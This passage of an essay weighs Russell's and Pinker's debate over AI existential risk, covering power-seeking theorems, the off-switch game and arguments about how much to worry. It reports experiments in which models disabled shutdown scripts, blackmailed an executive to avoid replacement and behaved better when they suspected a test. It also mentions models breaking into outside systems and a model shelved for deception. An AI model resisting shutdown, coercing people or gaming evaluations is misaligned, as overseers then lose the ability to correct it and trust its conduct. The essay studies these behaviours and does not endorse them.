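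The proof counters the charge that the whole worry is anthropomorphism, since nothing in it resembles a human motive. But it doesn't establish Omohundro's claim about resources, which the paper offers only as a conjecture. The theorems cover only perfect planners in finite worlds. They also count every reshuffling of an objective equally, while real designers try to pick good objectives, as Turner and colleagues point out. And they don't establish when a machine that seeks power takes it away from people. On his website TurnTrout, Turner later extended the results to many imperfect planners. He found that the results depend on whether the same process could aim at many different goals.

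In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow also starts with random goals but gets weaker results. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, and asks which choices her desires would make more likely than chance. He finds a bias toward choices that leave less to luck, toward keeping her current desires, and toward having more choices later. He finds no general bias toward survival, self-improvement or gathering resources. For example, if Sia wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, gathering resources would delay her.

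Sia's errand is almost the same as the coffee robot's, but nobody threatens to switch her off. Whether a machine has reason to seek power therefore depends on its situation as well as its goal, so a theorem about goals alone can't predict much. However, Gallow's result about desires supports Russell against LeCun, because it suggests that a machine would tend to resist having new terms added to its objective.

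A machine may not pursue power even if power would be useful to it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An argument for existential catastrophe needs a much stronger premise than that power is useful, namely that many agents would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. An ordinary mistake in a machine's values does not imply this. For example, a system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but not dangerous.

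Russell could reply that a machine whose objective omits people gives them no weight, so it has no scruples to hold it back. That reply works only if the objective omits people as completely as in the coffee example, and Thorstad is right that neither usefulness nor the theorems establish this. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney finds "at least an element of truth" in the instrumental argument but thinks it may predict little, because one often can't tell which option brings more power without knowing the agent's goals. It predicts more for an agent with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, because such power would help with almost any goal. The argument is therefore stronger for the kind of machine Russell had in mind than for today's systems.

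### A machine that doesn't know what people want

Russell's solution is to stop giving machines a fixed objective. He wants a machine that tries to satisfy human preferences, is uncertain what they are, and learns about them from people's behavior. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016), which Russell coauthored, analyzes how such a machine would treat its off switch. The machine can carry out a plan at once, switch itself off, or announce the plan and let a person decide whether to allow it.

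Suppose the machine thinks the plan is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4:

- Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Letting a well-informed person decide is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because she allows the good plan and stops the bad one.

The machine leaves its off switch alone because a person's decision whether to press it is evidence of whether the machine's plan is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that deferring to a rational person is never worse than going ahead without her or switching itself off, and is strictly better if the machine is unsure whether the plan is good or bad.

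The result is less reassuring when people make mistakes. If the machine is certain that the plan is worth +10 and the person errs one time in ten, deferring yields 9 on average and acting yields 10, so the machine has no reason to defer. With the original payoffs and the same error rate, it stops deferring even when it is only about 95% sure that the plan is good.

Sometimes a machine should ignore people. In the paper's example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the child switch it off. But a machine far more capable than people might come to see every adult as equally unfit to switch it off. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) makes the same criticism, that a robot too certain of what people want has less reason to defer to them if it knows they are irrational. Designers can't just make the machine as unsure as possible about what people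 want, because then it would be useless.

Ryan Carey raised a deeper problem in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018). The machine has to start with a range of preferences that people might have. If programmers get that range wrong, the machine can become confident of something false and ignore the off switch. Programmers can therefore still misspecify the machine's goal by making a mistake about which goals are possible. Carey suggested relying instead on a small, separately verified part of the system that obeys shutdown commands.

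Russell also said his proposal could fail because human preferences change. In the off-switch game, a machine that could talk the person into liking the −20 plan would get her permission to carry it out. Designers can't forbid all influence, since anything a machine does will affect what people want at least a little. They would have to say which changes are reasonable, and Russell admitted, "We don't know the answer to that."

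### Experiments on self-preservation

Companies have not built today's language models on Russell's plan, and nobody programmed them to stay switched on. In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit that tests AI for dangerous behavior, gave models a series of simple math problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next one would run a shutdown program. The models could edit that program, and OpenAI's o3 disabled it in 79 of 100 runs. When instructed to allow itself to be shut down, o3 still disabled the program in 7 of 100 runs.

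Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thought the models were confused about which instruction took priority. When they added a statement that shutdown mattered more than finishing the problems, the resistance disappeared in the models they tried. Palisade then tested more models with clearer instructions. *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025) reported that some still interfered with shutdown, in up to 97% of runs under some conditions.

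DeepMind's explanation supports both sides. A model that treats shutdown as an obstacle to finishing its problems behaves like Russell's coffee robot, without any wish to dominate anyone. LeCun would have recommended fixing this by stating which takes priority.

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) is harder to explain this way. Anthropic gave 16 models from several developers access to a fictional firm's email. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs and GPT-4.1 in 80%. Models almost never did so when they faced neither replacement nor a conflict over goals. But they sometimes blackmailed him even when the replacement would pursue the same goal, which makes little sense as instrumental reasoning, because the job would get done anyway.

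A likelier explanation is that the models learned from human writing, in which characters who face death usually fight back. If so, Pinker's account of dominance needs amending, because natural selection shaped the people who wrote the text, and engineers who train a machine on it can unintentionally give it human motives.

Tests like these can show that a behavior is possible, and they are strong evidence against the idea that a machine won't resist shutdown unless someone builds in the urge. But the researchers looked for situations that would produce the behavior, so the tests don't measure how often it happens in ordinary use. Anthropic deliberately left its models few other options and knew of no such case in real use. In a version that asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test, the model blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it said the situation was real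 and in 6.5% of those where it said it was a test. Neither experiment supports the stronger prediction that machines will gather as much power as they can. The models tried to finish a task or keep their position, and the Claude models that broke into outside systems in 2026 were also pursuing an assigned task.

If later models behaved better in such tests, that would give some support to Pinker's trust in engineers. But a machine with a harmful goal would have an instrumental reason to behave well whenever it suspected a test, so a low rate of bad behavior is weakest as evidence about the machines that worry Russell most.

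## How much to worry now

Pinker also argued that worry itself does harm. He expected people to reply that even a small chance of extinction deserves attention because the damage would be so great. In the Future of Life Institute conversation, he answered that worry can make people abandon useful technology, as he thought it had with nuclear power and genetically modified crops. He said it also encourages a kind of arithmetic that can justify spending any amount on anything, and draws clever people away from climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, which everyone agrees are real dangers.

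### Killer gerbils and expected deaths

Some writers on existential risk multiply the probability of a disaster by the number of people it would harm. They count everyone who might live before the sun expands, or the far larger number of digital minds that might exist if people settled other star systems. The total is so large that even a minute chance of losing it outweighs any ordinary problem. Pinker said this reasoning applies to anything that isn't logically impossible, including the evolution of "toxic killer gerbils that will nibble everyone to death".

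The strength of this objection depends on the odds. About 8 billion people are alive today, so a 1% chance of killing them all means 80 million expected deaths, without counting anyone unborn. A one-in-a-trillion chance means 0.008 expected deaths. It would match the 1% risk only if one counted about 10²⁰ people, some ten billion times as many as are alive now. Pinker's objection therefore defeats arguments that combine tiny odds with vast future populations, but not an argument that starts from a 1% risk.

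Another problem with tiny odds is that if someone claims a one-in-a-trillion chance that AI safety research will prevent extinction, someone else can claim the same chance that it will cause extinction, and nobody can tell which is right.

Pinker mentioned that traffic accidents kill a million and a quarter people a year. An extinction risk of about 1 in 6,400 equals the same number of expected deaths. To dismiss the risk from AI as too small, Pinker needs a reason to put it well below that. His arguments give reasons to doubt particular scenarios, but they don't yield an estimate that low.

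Russell had invited the gerbil objection in 2014 by arguing that a "more-than-infinitesimal" possibility was enough to justify concern. But most people who worry about AI today give much higher odds. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences. He reports that more than half gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power.

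These figures are opinions, because nobody has the data to calculate them. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) objects that a percentage lends authority to a wild claim. Pinker now makes a similar objection. He calls such estimates "moods with decimal points", according to *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satirical scorecard (Robbins, 2026). This objection is better than the gerbil argument because it applies to large estimates as well as tiny ones, but it doesn't show that the risk is small. If nobody can tell whether the chance is 0.1% or 20%, the expected deaths lie between 8 million and 1.6 billion.

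How much effort a risk deserves also depends on whether the effort would help. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) considers what his colleagues might contribute, and calculates that lowering the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save more than eight million lives in expectation. It is unknown whether mathematicians can do that, but removing even a thousandth of a 1% risk would save 80,000 lives in expectation.

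Russell replied to the gerbil comparison that if people were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on breeding billions of toxic killer gerbils, Pinker would surely want someone to ask whether that was a good idea. Killer gerbils are wildly improbable partly because nobody is trying to make them, while companies are trying very hard to make powerful AI. Pinker answered that the money was not going into "super-optimizers tasked with curing cancer and with the power to kidnap people". That was true, but companies could build a dangerous system without intending to.

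### Opposite lessons from Chernobyl

Both men regretted the loss of nuclear power. Russell, who has a house in France, where most electricity is nuclear, praised nuclear power as cheap, reliable and low in carbon. Pinker wished other countries had done what France did, which would have helped greatly in solving climate change. They disagreed about what had gone wrong with nuclear power elsewhere.

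Pinker blamed fear. He said that the Three Mile Island accident killed no one, that people at Fukushima died because of a botched evacuation, and that even Chernobyl killed only a fraction of the number who die every day from burning fossil fuels. He said the reaction to Chernobyl is "exactly how we should not deal with the dangers ...".

Russell blamed the nuclear industry for telling everyone that nothing could go wrong. He compared people who won't discuss how AI might fail to the Communist Party committee in Chernobyl, which kept insisting that nothing bad was happening. In a healthy safety culture, an engineer who sees a plan to pump molten sodium around a reactor can ask what would happen if it touched the water on the turbine side without being accused of opposing electricity. Fukushima worried Russell even more in one respect, because nobody could call the Japanese industry unsophisticated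 or unconcerned with safety.

Pinker's comparison of deaths is roughly right. Russell later put Chernobyl's indirect toll at "maybe tens of thousands" on the podcast *The Diary Of A CEO* (*The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI*, 2025). By common estimates, fossil-fuel pollution kills several million people a year, or around 10,000 a day, so even Russell's figure equals a few days of those deaths.

Russell's history is less reliable. He said Chernobyl had shrunk the nuclear industry by a factor of ten or more, but the world's reactors generated considerably more electricity in 2020 than in 1986. American utilities had already stopped ordering new reactors by the end of the 1970s, largely because costs were rising and demand was growing more slowly. This counts against Pinker too, since fear only partly explains the decline.

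Russell's better example was synthetic biology, where researchers thought early about how to avoid creating new diseases. Genetic engineering is a well-documented precedent. In 1974 biologists paused some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The next year they agreed on safety rules at a conference in Asilomar, California, and went back to work. The pause did not prevent the technology from being developed, and by 1982 patients could buy human insulin made by bacteria.

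But the same technology later produced genetically modified crops, which much of Europe rejected although they had caused no disaster. Pinker's example complicates Russell's argument that people reject a technology when its makers neglect safety, because people sometimes reject one even when its makers don't. Still, the example gives engineers no reason to keep quiet about a failure they can foresee. Pinker agreed that engineers should look for failures, but he objected to calling those failures "existential".

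### Whether AI takes attention from other problems

Pinker said that "we are misallocating our worry budget" and cited past worries that proved mistaken. One was the 1970s fear of running out of petroleum, when the problem turned out to be too much of it. In 2023 he complained that parts of the effective altruism movement, which tries to use evidence to do the most good, had shifted their focus from preventing malaria to filling the galaxy with digital minds (Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023)).

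*Why Can't Steven Pinker and AI Safety Altruists Get Along?* (Freitas-Groff, 2018) had already pointed out that this begs the question. Money spent on AI risk is misallocated only if the risk isn't serious, and a list of past false alarms can't show that. The same list would count just as much against worrying about climate change.

In their 2025 paper *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested one version of the claim, that talk of extinction makes people care less about the harm AI does now. In three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, they showed participants news headlines about catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits of AI, and then asked what worried them. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms.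 Participants worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophe throughout.

That is good evidence against the idea that the public has a fixed amount of worry to divide among risks, at least over the few minutes of a survey. It is weaker evidence about newspapers and legislatures, which have limited time. Gary Marcus, Pinker's old ally in the argument about neural networks, still thinks constant attention to "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" has made AI's present harms worse (Marcus 2026, *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*).

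Pinker was mostly concerned about talent, which the experiments didn't measure. The careers organization 80,000 Hours estimated that only about 400 people worldwide were working directly on existential risk from AI in 2022, two years after the debate. If all of them had gone into climate research instead, that field would have grown only slightly.

The field has since attracted more prominent people. In the summer of 2026 the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman received a Fields Medal and immediately announced that he was leaving mathematics for AI safety. According to Gowers, his reasons included fear of extinction and a belief that the kind of mathematics he liked doing had little future. Since he came from mathematics, his move didn't take a researcher away from climate science. Gowers is closer to the case Pinker had in mind, because climate change had been his main worry until he agreed to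 advise Tsimerman's new institute.

Some work on AI risk also helps with the problems on Pinker's list. Russell fears, for example, that someone will use AI to engineer a pandemic, and defenses against that would also help against other pandemics.

### Early warnings and restrictions

In 2020, Russell said he did not find it "particularly plausible" that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity. He expected early warnings, and thought that if researchers then couldn't work out how to prevent the problem, people would "put very strong restrictions on further development" or find a way to make the systems provably safe. He and Pinker both expected a good outcome but disagreed about how to ensure it.

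Russell's optimism, though, depended on people worrying in time. If everyone relaxed because of his forecast, nobody would be looking for the warnings, and the forecast would no longer be justified. Pinker thought ordinary engineering would deal with the problem without any special alarm.

The warnings have arrived, both in the break-ins during cybersecurity tests and in problems OpenAI found with a model it had planned to release in October 2026 as GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported in September that the company had shelved the model because it fell short of internal standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Russell commented, "I think it's about time" (The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*).

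Both Pinker and Russell can cite this case in their favor. OpenAI tested its product, found it deceptive and didn't sell it, as Pinker said engineers would. It also had a commercial reason, because few customers want a model that deceives them. But Russell had predicted restrictions on development, and OpenAI held back only one release and brought out a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

Anthropic went further that month. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay training its next large model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the decision. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The estimate comes from a forecasting model and could be well off,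 but Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research, so progress will not stop during the delay.

A voluntary delay by one company shows that a leading developer can slow down without waiting for a disaster, which Russell had come to doubt, but it falls short of the "very strong restrictions" he expected. In the December 2025 podcast interview, he said company heads felt trapped in a race because investors would replace anyone who stopped. One of them had told him that governments would regulate only after a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, and considered that the best case. Russell said he saw the same two possibilities, a disaster of that size or a complete loss of control. In 2020 he had used Chernobyl as an example of what AI researchers should avoid if they wanted the public to accept their technology.

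Russell has not given up on AI. When an interviewer asked whether he would press a button to stop all progress in the field, he answered "Not yet", because he thought there was still a decent chance of guaranteeing safety. He also still expected human-level AI to take longer than the heads of AI companies did. But he now asks more of governments. In October 2025 he signed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and the public strongly supports it. In Handelsblatt's *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden* (2026), he said that companies should have to prove that their systems are safe and useful to people, though he admitted that "safe" is much harder to define for AI than for an aircraft.

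In February 2026, Russell called on governments to put the brakes on AI development (Forster, in *AI 'arms race' risks human extinction, warns top computing expert*). He accused them of letting companies play "Russian roulette with every human being on earth" (Gairola (2026), in *Stuart Russell Says AI Could Turn Humans 'Into Less Than A Human*). Russian roulette with one bullet in six chambers carries about a 17% chance of death. Russell cites comparable estimates from the heads of AI companies, including one of up to 25% from Amodei. The gerbil objection doesn't apply to this argument, but the objection to invented percentages does.

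### Pinker's exchange with Scott Alexander

Pinker's position has changed less. In September 2026 Alexander challenged him to a public debate. Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, declined, saying that such debates reward clever put-downs, and apologized for any offense he had given. He stood by his view that most of the doom scenarios are "preposterous", beginning with the paperclip machine. According to the article's subtitle, the dangers of AI are real but "doomerism may be counterproductive".

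Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replied that the case for concern doesn't need an elaborate theory of intelligence. He argued that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the everyday sense, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that nobody has a good reason to think progress will stop just short of human ability. He also reviewed Pinker's past predictions about AI. In 2022, for instance, Pinker doubted that larger models would overcome failures such as being unable to add one trophy to two, but GPT-4 could do it. That record is a reason to distrust Pinker's sense of what AI won't be able to do, but it has little bearing on what a more capable system would want, so it doesn't refute most of his case about goals and power.

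Pinker answered at length in November with *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026). It opens with the ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario by Alexander and the AI Futures Project in which an AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. Pinker writes that Alexander puts the chance of extinction by AI at between one in five and one in three, and that he and the AI Futures Project considered 2027, then about six weeks away, the most likely year. This is unfair to them, because they meant the most likely year for very capable AI to arrive, and the passage Pinker quotes puts the killing in mid-2030.

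Since 2020, Pinker has added the argument, reported by Robbins, that AI's dependence on people for chips and electricity is insurance against an apocalypse. Robbins reports that Alexander instead expects people to hand over control. Dependence protects people as long as they run the factories. In the *AI 2027* ending, however, the AI spends three months covering the land with its own factories and solar panels before it kills anyone, so Pinker needs to explain why people would never let an AI get that far.

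Pinker and Alexander disagree less about how much to worry than their tone suggests. According to Robbins, both consider AI dangerous and want regulation, and neither wants to ban the current technology. Pinker's safeguards include making companies liable for the harm they cause, while Alexander wants limits on computing power. Liability works well for damage that a company can survive and a court can assess. It can't compensate anyone for extinction, so whether it is enough depends on how likely extinction is, which Pinker and Alexander disagree about.

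Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, takes a position between theirs. In June 2026 he said he had found no compelling argument that AI will cause a catastrophe by default, but that the possibility justifies a great deal of work. This resembles Russell's view in 2020. The position is consistent because a 1% chance of extinction would be far from the default outcome, but still a greater risk than most people would accept when boarding an aircraft.
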